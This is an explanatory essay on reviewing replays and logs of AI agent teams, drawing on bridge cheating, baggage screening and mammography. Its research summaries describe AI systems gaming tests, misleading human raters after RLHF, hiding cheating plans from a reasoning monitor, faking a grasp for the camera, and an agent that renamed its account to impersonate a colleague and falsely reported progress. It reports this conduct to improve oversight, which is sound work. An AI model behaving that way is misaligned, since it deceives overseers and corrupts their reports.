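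Some of the best players in the world had sat within arm's length of these cards for years without seeing the pattern. A card has to point in some direction, so an opponent could look straight at a sideways one and learn nothing. This differs from the gorilla that radiologists overlooked, which is strange as soon as you see it. The pattern in the cards appears only after someone has compared many cards with many hands. Expertise at bridge doesn't help much with that, and it may even direct attention to which card a player chose and away from how he put it down.

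Patterns of this kind are also easy to find by accident. Suppose a viewer watches ten deals and considers 20 gestures, each of which could stand for any of ten facts about the hand, giving 200 possible codes. If each gesture and each fact is equally likely to be present or absent, a meaningless code has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting all ten deals. If we treat the codes as independent, the chance that at least one of the 200 fits is about 18 per cent.

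The remedy is to write the code down and then test it on deals that were not used to find it. A single meaningless code has less than one chance in a million of fitting 20 new deals. It is also best for one person to record the direction of each card without knowing the hands and for another to check the hands, because someone who hopes to confirm the code may see a slanted card as upright.

This would work for agents too. A rater who thinks that a robot's small left turn signals to its partner which door to use could find the pattern in half of the replays and test it in the other half, using the simulator's log to get the angle of every turn.

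### Why the code did not settle the case

The European Bridge League banned Fantoni and Nunes for five years in 2016 and barred them for life from playing as partners. They appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which overturned the decision in January 2018. The court's standard of proof, "comfortable satisfaction", is higher than a balance of probabilities but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court held that the league's evidence did not meet this standard for the charge that the two players had exchanged information through a code, which leaves open whether they did.

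The ruling astonished people who had seen how well the code fitted. But the fit between a card's direction and the hand is evidence about the player who put the card down. An exchange of information also needs a partner who reads the signal, and video of him looking at the table can't show that he did. The best evidence would be a series of decisions that made sense only if he knew what the signal meant, but experts can argue about every one of them because a good player sometimes makes a strange choice that works.

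With agents, a researcher can often settle the question by experiment. She can rerun the episode from just before the suspected signal, turn the first robot right instead of left, and change nothing else. If its partner now chooses a different door, the turn influenced the partner. Nobody could do this with a bridge match from 2014, and a reviewer who has only a video of the agents can't either.

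### When the rater's approval is the reward

The cheats and the bridge players had their own reasons to hide what they were doing. An agent without such a motive can still learn to hide a fault if its training rewards behaviour that looks good to people.

This happened in early experiments on learning from human judgement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was closer to the behaviour they wanted. A program learned to predict the answers by giving each clip a score, and the agent then trained to get high scores. If the clips have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is:

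P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) ÷ [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

If two clips have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises a clip's chance to 88 per cent. The method worked well for behaviour that is hard to define in code, such as a backflip, which a simulated robot learned from about 900 comparisons.

OpenAI reported in 2017 that a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball had instead moved between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. A person who can't tell this apart from a real grasp will choose each about half of the time, so the program that learns from those choices will give them equal scores. Hovering in front of a ball is easier than picking it up, and the reward didn't favor the real grasp. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

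Box surfing in the hide-and-seek game exploited the simulator in a way that any viewer could see. The hand fooled the people whose judgement trained it, so they were poorly placed to find the fault afterwards. A second camera at the side would have shown it at once.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether language models learn something similar. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training of this kind. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs, and people had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks.

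| | Wrong answers that people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 41% | 65% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

After training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59 to 35 per cent in the first task and from 70 to 52 per cent in the second. The trained models were better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented or selective evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests the evaluators thought to run.

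In 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code of these experiments and reported major bugs that made the training reward unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they did not find the effect. The results still show that people can get worse at spotting errors when a model has learned to produce convincing ones, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect.

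Another 2025 study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that the same pressure can teach a model to conceal its reasoning. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to make tests pass without solving the problem. Its written reasoning often included the plan explicitly, so a second model could catch the cheating by reading it. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever the second flagged cheating. With enough of this training, the first model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer included the plan.

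Reviewers can create a mild form of this pressure by choosing which agents to keep, even if no agent is trained on their verdicts. Say a company has 100 versions of a robot team, 20 of them faulty. Ten have obvious faults, which reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time, and ten have hidden faults, which they catch 10 per cent of the time. The reviewers reject nine teams with obvious faults and one with a hidden fault, a hit rate of 50 per cent. Nine of the ten faulty teams that remain have hidden faults, so new reviewers of the same ability would catch only 1.8 of the ten on average, a hit rate of 18 per cent.

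The first review removed the faults that people can see, so a hit rate measured on the original teams would be far too high for the teams that passed, even though reviewers are no worse at spotting faults than before.

### Judging from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) theoretically analyzes what happens when agents train on ratings from a person who sees only part of an episode and rates it by what she believes about the rest. Viewers of replays can be in this position, because some parts of an episode may never appear in a replay, such as the missing messages and goals described earlier.

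A small invented case shows how it works. A team of robots fetches boxes from a back room that isn't on camera and puts them on a table that is. One box in five gets damaged on the way. Delivering a sound box is worth 10 points and delivering a damaged one costs 10. Setting a damaged box aside, where the viewer can see it, is worth 0. The team could work in three ways:

- Under the plain method, it delivers the sound boxes and sets the damaged ones aside.
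- Under the hiding method, it delivers every box and turns any dents away from the camera.
- Under the display method, it sets damaged boxes aside and slowly turns every sound box in front of the camera, which wastes time worth 2 points per box.

A trusting viewer assumes a box on the table is sound unless she sees a dent, so she gives it 10 points. A suspicious viewer thinks a quarter of the boxes whose back she hasn't seen are damaged, so she values each of them at 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points. Both viewers notice the time wasted turning the boxes.

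| Method | True average per box | Trusting viewer's average | Suspicious viewer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Hiding | 6 | **10** | 5 |
| Display | 6.4 | 6.4 | **6.4** |

The plain method is the best, but a team trained on either viewer's ratings wouldn't learn it. Training on the trusting viewer's ratings produces a team that hides damage, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Training on the suspicious viewer's ratings produces a team that doesn't deceive her but spends its time proving that it has done nothing wrong, which they call overjustification.

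They prove that, under their assumptions, any failure of this kind must involve at least one of the two. The core of the argument is simple bookkeeping. For any method, the average rating is the true average, plus the average amount by which the viewer overestimates, minus the average amount by which she underestimates:

rating = true value + overestimate − underestimate

For the hiding method and the trusting viewer, this is 6 + 4 − 0 = 10. The 4 comes from her overestimating each damaged box by 20 points, with one box in five damaged. For the plain method and the suspicious viewer, it is 8 + 0 − 4 = 4.

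If the method a viewer rates highest has a lower true value than the best method, she must either overestimate it more than she does the best method or underestimate it less. This is true regardless of what the agents intend or whether they know that anyone is watching.

Asking the viewer to be more careful won't fix this, because the suspicious viewer is already careful and still picks the wrong team. Even if she knew that exactly one box in five was damaged, she would value an unturned box at 6 points, rate the plain method at 4.8 and still prefer the display. A second camera behind the table would let her see every dent without any turning. Her ratings would then equal the true averages, and she would rate the plain method higher.

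Where a second camera isn't possible, engineers could try to correct for what the viewer believes, an idea Lang and Forré develop in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). In the warehouse, an engineer who knew that the suspicious viewer gave unturned boxes a one in four chance of damage could work back from her rating of 5 to the 10 points she gives a sound box. He could then use the robots' own records to find out which boxes were sound. But he needs to know her beliefs fairly exactly. If he mistook her for the trusting viewer, he would conclude that she gives a sound box only 5 points.

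Viewers could also wait to rate until they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues tried this in *RLHS* (2025) with a chatbot that advised shoppers. When trained on ratings given right after the conversation, the chatbot learned to please shoppers at the expense of helping them. It helped them more when the ratings reflected what they would have learned after buying.

For the robots, this would mean opening the boxes before asking for a rating. This suits ratings used to train or select agents. It would spoil a test of how well people spot faults in replays, because a rater who knows that a box arrived broken can much more easily see where the robot dropped it.

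## Reviewing teams of language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents write programs, search the web and draft reports, so a replay of their work is mostly text. It contains the messages the agents sent each other, their tool calls (such as requests to run a program or open a web page), the results of those calls and the changes the agents made to files. If an agent used a browser, there may also be screenshots.

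*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a log from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who opened the log halfway through would see only an agent waiting for an answer, which is often the right thing to do.

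### Reading a log instead of watching movement

Much of the research on watching movement doesn't apply to logs, because the text stays still. Raters don't have to track moving targets, of which people can follow only about four, and camera angles and playback speed don't matter. Raters can search for a word or filter the log for messages between two agents. They can also read what the agents told each other, which a replay of moving symbols often leaves out.

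The findings about search and judgement probably apply here too. A rater still has to look in the right place, recognise the fault and decide to report it, and she will probably miss a larger share of the faults when they are rare. Specific questions should help her find the faults they mention. But these are inferences from experiments with images, and the studies of logs below did not test them directly.

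Logs can also be hard to interpret. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems, who said that related events could be far apart in the log and that they had to piece together the agents' plans by hand. One pointed out that a later action may make up for a failed one. A rater who reports every failed step could therefore list many that made no difference to the outcome.

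Another difficulty is that the agents write part of the log themselves. A simulator draws a robot where it is, but an agent can write that it has done something when it hasn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a person used a browser agent to order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the basket, and the person believed it, although the browser showed only two.

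Often nothing in the log marks a failure. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that about 75 per cent of failures produced no error signal. The agents finished normally and gave an answer that looked plausible but was unusable. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users of agents rated kinds of failure, and the kinds they rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. People who had met a failure before rated it easier to notice than people who hadn't. These ratings don't test whether people actually notice failures, but they fit the idea that raters should see labelled examples before they start.

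### Two interfaces for finding errors

Long logs are tiring to read, so several groups have built tools that summarise them. One of these, Sheng and colleagues' DiLLS, has three layers. The top layer lists the team's plans and whether it completed each part. The middle layer lists the steps the agents took to carry out one part, and the bottom layer is the original log. The tool fills the upper layers by prompting the language model to describe its own plans and progress.

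Twelve developers, mostly researchers in their twenties, tested DiLLS. Each reviewed two failed runs by Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs four others. In one run, the agents had to compare how many questions in a table from a 2001 article were about dogs and how many were about their owners. The developers had 20 minutes per run and used DiLLS for one and a plain chronological log for the other.

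Developers reported 3.67 failures on average with DiLLS and 2.25 with the plain log. The difference was statistically significant and was clearest for bad plans and skipped actions, which a reader can recognise only by comparing distant parts of the log. The developers also agreed more about the failures when they had DiLLS. All three reviewers of a run named the same 58 per cent of failures with DiLLS, compared with 20 per cent with the plain log.

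But Sheng and colleagues had no ground truth for how many failures each run contained, so they couldn't calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate. They did ask the developers to point to evidence for each failure, which should have discouraged guessing. The greater agreement is hard to interpret because everyone who used DiLLS for a run saw the same summary and could have picked up the same mistakes from it. One developer noticed that the display had wrongly counted it as progress when the agents found the article's web page a second time and again failed to get the information.

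Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, knew which answers were correct. In the last of their three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers from a browser agent, four with a standard log and four with a new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The new interface listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement and what the agent had assumed. Each item linked to the relevant place in the log. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could check things on the web.

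Participants gave the right verdict 72.9 per cent of the time with the standard log and 77.1 per cent with the new interface, a difference of two answers out of 48. Readers can work out which two from the paper's averages.

| | Standard log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that they rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
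| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants did not catch any more errors with the new interface. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, although with so few people this could be chance. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right.

This result is compatible with the DiLLS result because participants in the two studies had different tasks. The developers using DiLLS knew that the run had failed and had to find out why, so a summary that showed an unfinished part of the plan gave them a good place to start. The people in the Microsoft study had to decide whether anything was wrong. The measures also differed, since a longer list of suspected failures may include mistaken ones and so doesn't show that people reached correct verdicts. Confidence rose in both studies (from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS), but the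 Microsoft result is a good reason not to treat higher confidence as a sign of accuracy.

An earlier Microsoft study suggests that the misplaced confidence arises partly because an agent's process can seem reasonable even when its answer is wrong. Twelve people, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, tried three kinds of summary. They caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a text that linked to evidence and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still include a misread price, which a flowchart doesn't show.

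A list of requirements can also mislead raters. The researchers made the lists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. Raters who use such a tool should verify each tick.

### Labelling the first mistake

Someone has to decide where a fault is before raters can be scored on locating it. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review a browser agent's failed attempts at 165 tasks, such as finding a shop's best-selling products. For each failure, the reviewers marked the first consequential error, defined as the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that seriously reduced the agent's chance of finishing the task with the actions it had left.

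The reviewers trusted the state of the website most, followed by the screenshots, the recorded results of actions and the agent's final answer. They trusted the agent's own notes least and could never use them to overrule the other evidence. That was sensible, because in seven of 102 failed runs the agent claimed in its notes that the task was 100 per cent complete.

The most common fault, in 32 of those 102 runs, was scrolling up and down without finding anything new. In 13 runs the agent answered before it had the evidence, and in another 13 it ran out of actions while still exploring. Some errors were omissions. In one run the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but stopped without running the report, so a reviewer looking for a wrong action wouldn't have found one.

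The review also corrected the automatic scoring. With the best set-up, the scoring program had accepted 51 of the 165 attempts, and the reviewers found 12 more that had succeeded. They checked only attempts that the program had rejected, so the score could only go up, and any failed attempts that the program had accepted would have stayed in the total.

Gan and colleagues don't report how often two reviewers chose the same first error. Other groups have measured agreement on different questions about multi-agent failures, usually with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

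κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters answer a yes/no question and each says yes half the time, they agree on 50 per cent of cases by chance. If they agree on 70 per cent, kappa is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.

Three experts labelling 15 runs with a widely used list of 14 failure modes reached a very high kappa of 0.88. They had refined the definitions over repeated rounds of checking their agreement, so newcomers would probably agree less. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached only 0.398 on whether agents had properly grounded the information they shared. One such failure was stating a count without confirming it. Reviewers can see in the record whether an agent repeated a step, but they have to judge whether it confirmed something well enough, and many coordination failures require this kind of judgement. The models that judged failures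 in *MAESTRO* also disagreed with each other when they had the same information, so replacing people with models doesn't remove the problem.

Reviewers may also never see the rarer failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 specific types of failure. A random sample of 50 runs contained about 21 of the types on average, and finding nearly all of them took 2,000 runs. Poor information sharing was among the types that took the most runs to find. All of these runs had failed, so reviewers would need a much larger sample for a team that usually succeeds.

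### Where the faults began

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a popular collection of logs from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. The labels identify the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the step whose correction would have avoided the failure.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, to find the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure. The median position of this fault was 18 per cent of the way through a run, or around step 9 in a 50-step run. It came before the human-labelled decisive step in 37 of the 88 runs, at the same step in 40 and after it in 11. When it came earlier, the agents had usually written a wrong assumption into their plan or list of facts, and one of them acted on it at the decisive step.

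Wang and colleagues used the language model Claude for this annotation instead of people, giving each log to a separate instance with written instructions. They report no check of whether its answers agreed with those of human annotators on the same questions. The model had to cite a step for each fault, so a reader can check its work. But the distance between "earliest fault" and "decisive step" comes partly from how the terms are defined, and it doesn't prove that the people who labelled Who&When overlooked anything. The useful lesson for raters is to read the opening plan carefully, even if the trouble seems to start much later.

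In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 19, they mentioned it but carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. These counts don't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general, because the sample included only failed runs. A team that noticed and corrected its mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out. Still, people reviewing failed runs can often find the evidence they need in the log.

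A simple text search of the 58 Who&When runs that used Magentic-One found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the directing agent and ended the run. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers blamed an agent other than the directing one in 21 of those 25 runs. That agent may well have made a real mistake earlier, but a reviewer who asks only which agent was at fault can't name the software.

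### Scoring a diagnosis by rerunning the episode

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, object to scoring a diagnosis by whether it matches a label, because there may be several places where a run could have been saved. They score it by whether it works. The reviewer names one step in a failed run and one action that the agent should have taken there. A program then does the following:

1. It restores the task to its exact state before that step.
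2. It carries out the reviewer's action instead of the agent's, and lets the same agent continue alone. It does this five times.
3. It goes back to the same point and repeats the agent's original action, again letting the agent continue five times.

The third step is a placebo. Language models don't do the same thing every time, so an agent may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody has corrected anything. When the researchers repeated the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agents went on to succeed 27.7 per cent of the time. The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, subtracts this kind of luck:

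causal repair = (successes with the new action ÷ k) − (successes with the original action ÷ k)

Here k, the number of reruns, was five. The reviewers were all language models, so the results don't show how well people would do.

In one run, an agent in a simulated online shop had to refund a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it, but the email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 reviewers rewrote the email at step 43. Seven of their versions led to success in all five attempts, compared with one in five for the original email, so each scored 100 − 20 = 80 points. Another reviewer changed a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five with its original refund, so this change scored −60. A test that compared step numbers would have treated this reviewer as only one step off.

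Agreement with the majority was a poor guide to success more generally. The model that most often chose the same step as the others came eighth for causal repair. (None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the exact places mean little.)

Canale and Soulis also tested whether a reviewer that can explain a failure afterwards could have prevented it. In the live version, the reviewer followed a run without knowing how it would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, it could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but could intervene only once. Four models did both tasks on the same 62 failing runs.

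| Reviewer (all models) | Causal repair after the run | Causal repair live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

The difference was statistically significant for only one of the four models, GPT-6.1 Sol. In 40 per cent of the runs, this model intervened live at an earlier step than the one it named afterwards. It usually made the agent read a document or look up an order instead of correcting the action, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. The difference may therefore have more to do with this model's habits than with live review in general.

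A person could take the same test, since she would only have to name a step and an action. Researchers could then score human reviewers without asking other people for the right answer. Like a partner swap, the test changes one thing and measures the result. But it only works for tasks that a program can restore exactly, which rules out most work on live websites. It would also have to change for teams. The shop had only one agent, and fixing some coordination failures may require two agents to act differently at the same time. A reviewer who understood such a failure perfectly could still score zero if she were allowed to change only one action.

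### Checks that nobody makes

Some failures happen because every agent leaves a job to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for it in teams of Claude models (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

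In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager divided it among eight coders, who couldn't contact one another directly. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

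Another Claude model read the logs of the sepsis runs and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three behaviours. In the news task, the same adjustment only reduced the difference from 12 points to 10. Srinivasan and colleagues note that they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the sepsis result doesn't prove that the differences in behaviour caused the gap.

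Whether a rater could see any of this in a log depends on how the responsibility was lost.

| What the agents did | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| One saw the problem and said someone else should fix it | A sentence passing the job on |
| One saw it and argued that it didn't need fixing | A sentence making excuses |
| One saw it and carried on without comment | A bad test result with no response |
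| None tested the finished program | No entry at all |

A careful reader could find the first two, and searching for phrases such as "not my task" might help. The third is harder to find because the reader has to recognise that a number is bad and then notice that nobody reacted to it. The last leaves nothing to read. It was probably common, since an agent discovered harm in only about 27 per cent of the ordinary teams' sepsis runs and 7 per cent of their news runs. However, some of the other runs may have had little harm to discover.

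The model that annotated the logs also had an advantage over a typical rater, because the researchers told it beforehand how many patients the finished program had missed. Without that information, a rater would see eight coders who each finished their assigned module, and could reasonably conclude that the team had worked well together.

She would do better to start by listing the checks that somebody should have made, then search the log for each one. For the sepsis program, she would look for the command that runs the whole program on the patient records. If the log doesn't contain that command, no agent knew how the program performed, even if their messages were tidy.

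Adding agents to review each coder's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the researchers asked those agents to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's files. This should also make human review easier, because the rater knows which agent's log to open first.

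## Setting up a replay review and reading its results

Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for reviewing replays of agent teams. The steps below borrow from years of research on how accurately people search airport baggage X-rays and mammograms. Both jobs involve looking for rare faults among many sound cases, but the images are still, so the results apply to replays only by analogy. The running example is an imaginary team of six warehouse robots.

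### Writing the question and checking the recording

A review question should name one event and a unit to count, such as "In what share of episodes does a robot keep a loaded teammate waiting at a doorway when it could have moved aside?" "Do the robots work well together?" is too vague, because one rater may look for collisions and another for idle robots. Someone can establish the right answer to the first question independently by rerunning each episode with the blocking robot moved aside. The organisers should write down beforehand what result would change their plans, such as a blockage in more than 1 per cent of episodes, because this determines how many episodes the raters need to watch.

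If the question is too vague, raters will flag the same episode for different reasons, or one will list ten times as many faults as another. A narrow question can make raters miss other faults, just as most radiologists searching for lung nodules missed a large breast tumour. A separate viewing with no set question may catch some unexpected faults, but its results shouldn't count towards the rate of blocked doorways.

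Someone then has to check that the replays show enough to answer the question. Otherwise, a low hit rate could be due to either the raters or the display. One way to check is to take ten episodes with known blockages, tell a viewer what happened in each, and ask them to point to the evidence. If the viewer can't, perhaps because the display doesn't show which robots are carrying boxes, the raters won't find the fault either. If the viewer can, the evidence is on the screen, but raters may still miss it because they haven't been told what to look for.

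### Choosing the view, the speed and the agents to follow

Six robots make 15 pairs, and a rater who follows four of the robots covers only six of those pairs. To judge blocked doorways, it makes more sense to have each rater watch one doorway, because she will see every pair that meets there. To judge a hand-over that starts in one room and ends in another, a rater should follow one pair throughout.

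A fixed overhead camera suits the doorway question, as long as the rater can switch to a robot's own view to check what information was available to it. She should watch at normal speed and use slow motion only to check facts, because slow motion can make behaviour look more deliberate.

The organisers can tell from the faults that raters miss whether the view or playback speed was a bad choice. If raters find most of the blockages in the middle of the screen but few at the edges, the view is probably too wide. If they miss mainly brief blockages, the playback may be too fast. The organisers can compare two views by showing each to half of the raters, with the same known faults in both.

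Long sessions also make raters less accurate. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload had a 2 per cent drop in hit rate after ten minutes, followed by an increasingly fast decline. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that period. Twenty minutes is a sensible starting point for replays too, but the organisers should check how their own raters do. They should track false alarms as well as hits, to tell whether raters are paying less attention or have shifted their criterion for flagging something.

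### Training the raters

Before they start, raters should study labelled examples and learn how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The examples of sound behaviour should include some that look strange, such as a robot that reverses all the way to a shelf.

Testing raters on new episodes will show whether the training worked. If they do well only on episodes they have already seen, they have memorised those episodes. If their false alarms rise along with their hits, they may simply be reporting more of everything.

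At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they can go back to inspecting bags. A similar rule for raters would need a long test. If the test had only ten faults and a pass mark of seven, a rater who finds 70 per cent of faults in the long run would fail through bad luck about 35 per cent of the time.

### Adding seeded faults

Seeded faults are known faults that the organisers place among the real episodes to measure how many the raters find. Airports do this with software called threat image projection, which inserts an image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports a threat learns at once whether it was fake. Seeding also makes threats less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

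The largest test of the method comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed almost 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To see how many a fair score requires, they split each screener's results in half and checked whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other. From this they calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has:

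reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

In the first half-year, 93 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals need at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. By the formula, reaching 0.9 takes a test 3.9 times as long, or about 360 fake threats. Few replay reviews will have that many test items, so the organisers should usually pool the raters' results rather than rank individual raters.

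Buser and colleagues also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more fake threats also found more real items, so the scores reflect skill. But the hit rate in the covert tests was 79 per cent, lower than for the fake threats, so a hit rate for seeded faults probably overstates the hit rate for real ones.

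Fake threats may be easier to find because some look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images containing fake threats. They judged 34 per cent unrealistic, either because the threat was oddly placed, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or because no terrorist would hide it there. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a follow-up with 83 other screeners, estimated that threats lying at an unnatural angle raised the airport's overall hit rate by only about one percentage point. That estimate doesn't include implausible hiding places, which may matter more.

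To seed a blocked doorway, an engineer can restore the simulator to the moment when a robot enters it, make the robot stop there for 15 seconds and let everything else run as usual. The teammates will react as they would to a real blockage. If she edited only the video, they would drive on as if the doorway were clear. In other episodes, she should stop a robot where it blocks nobody, so that raters can't succeed just by spotting any stopped robot. Those episodes also help to measure false alarms, which Buser and colleagues couldn't do because the airport they studied recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners had rejected, and many of those contained forbidden liquids or other items that broke the rules.

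After reporting a fake threat, the airport's screeners had to inspect the bag again without it. Raters should likewise watch the original version of a seeded episode, or they may overlook a real fault in it. They should also see each seeded fault only once. The airport's average hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images.

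Seeded faults test raters only on the kinds of fault the organisers thought of. It is best to report the hit rate for each kind separately, because a high rate for blocked doorways does not show that raters would notice a misleading message.

### Assigning independent readers

More reviewers should find more faults. If five reviewers each have the 23.3 per cent hit rate of the structured group in the StarCraft experiment, and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds a given fault is:

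1 − (1 − 0.233)⁵ = 1 − 0.767⁵ ≈ 0.73

This 73 per cent is too high if the reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose a shelf hides half of the faults from the camera, and each reviewer finds 46.6 per cent of the rest, which is still 23.3 per cent of all faults. Together, the five find almost 96 per cent of the visible faults, or 48 per cent of the total. If all five always noticed the same faults, together they would find only 23.3 per cent, the same as one reviewer.

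Radiologists seem to share some blind spots. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists had read without knowing each other's verdict. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found 82 more. A further check found six, and doctors diagnosed another 162 before the next round of screening. The first readers found 71 per cent of these 866 cancers, but the second readers found only 33 per cent of the 250 that the first readers had missed.

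Some of the 162 later cancers were probably not visible at the time of screening. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, reviewers who know about such cancers can see 20 to 25 per cent of them on the earlier mammograms. If a quarter of the 162 were visible, the first readers found 83 per cent of the visible cancers, and the second readers found 64 per cent of those the first had missed. The overlap is then smaller, but a second reader still adds less than we would expect if the two readings were independent.

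Two raters who watch from different cameras, or follow different robots, will probably miss fewer of the same faults than two who do the same job. Neither should know the other's verdict. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites research in which second readers who couldn't see the first reader's opinion found more cancers and sent more women for further tests. If two raters miss nearly the same set of seeded faults, a third with the same instructions is unlikely to catch many of them.

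### Settling disagreements

False alarms are a bigger problem when faults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 episodes are faulty, and a rater has a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. She reports 12 of the 20 faulty episodes but also 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 12 of her 110 reports are correct, a precision of 11 per cent.

With a second rater of the same ability, the result depends on how the organisers treat disagreements. The table assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

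| Rule | Faulty episodes reported | Sound episodes reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| Two raters, either report counts | 17 | 186 | 8% |
| Two raters, both must report | 7 | 10 | 42% |
| Two raters, a third settles disagreements | 13 | 27 | 32% |

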